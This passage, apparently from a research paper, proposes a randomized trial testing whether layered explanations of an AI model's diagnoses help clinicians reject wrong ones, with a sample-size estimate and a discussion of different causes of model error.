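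A direct test would use one model and one set of images, and randomly assign clinicians to see the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a flat list of findings, or the diagnosis with the same findings arranged in levels. Using separate groups would avoid the problem of repeated images in the melanoma studies. Many of the model's diagnoses would have to be wrong. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who saw no explanation rejected 37% of the model's wrong diagnoses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 37% to 47%, researchers would need about 380 readings of wrong diagnoses in each group. If each clinician read 20 of them, each group would need at least 19 clinicians, and probably more, because readings by the same clinician tend to be similar.

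The wrong diagnoses should also have different causes. In some, the model would have misread one elemental finding, such as washout. In others, all the findings would be right, but the rule would not suit the patient or the vocabulary would lack the finding that matters. The levels of the explanation could plausibly help a radiologist catch the misread washout, because the radiologist can follow the diagnosis down to it. They could make the radiologist's decision worse when the findings are correct but the rule is unsuitable, so an average over all the wrong diagnoses might show no effect.
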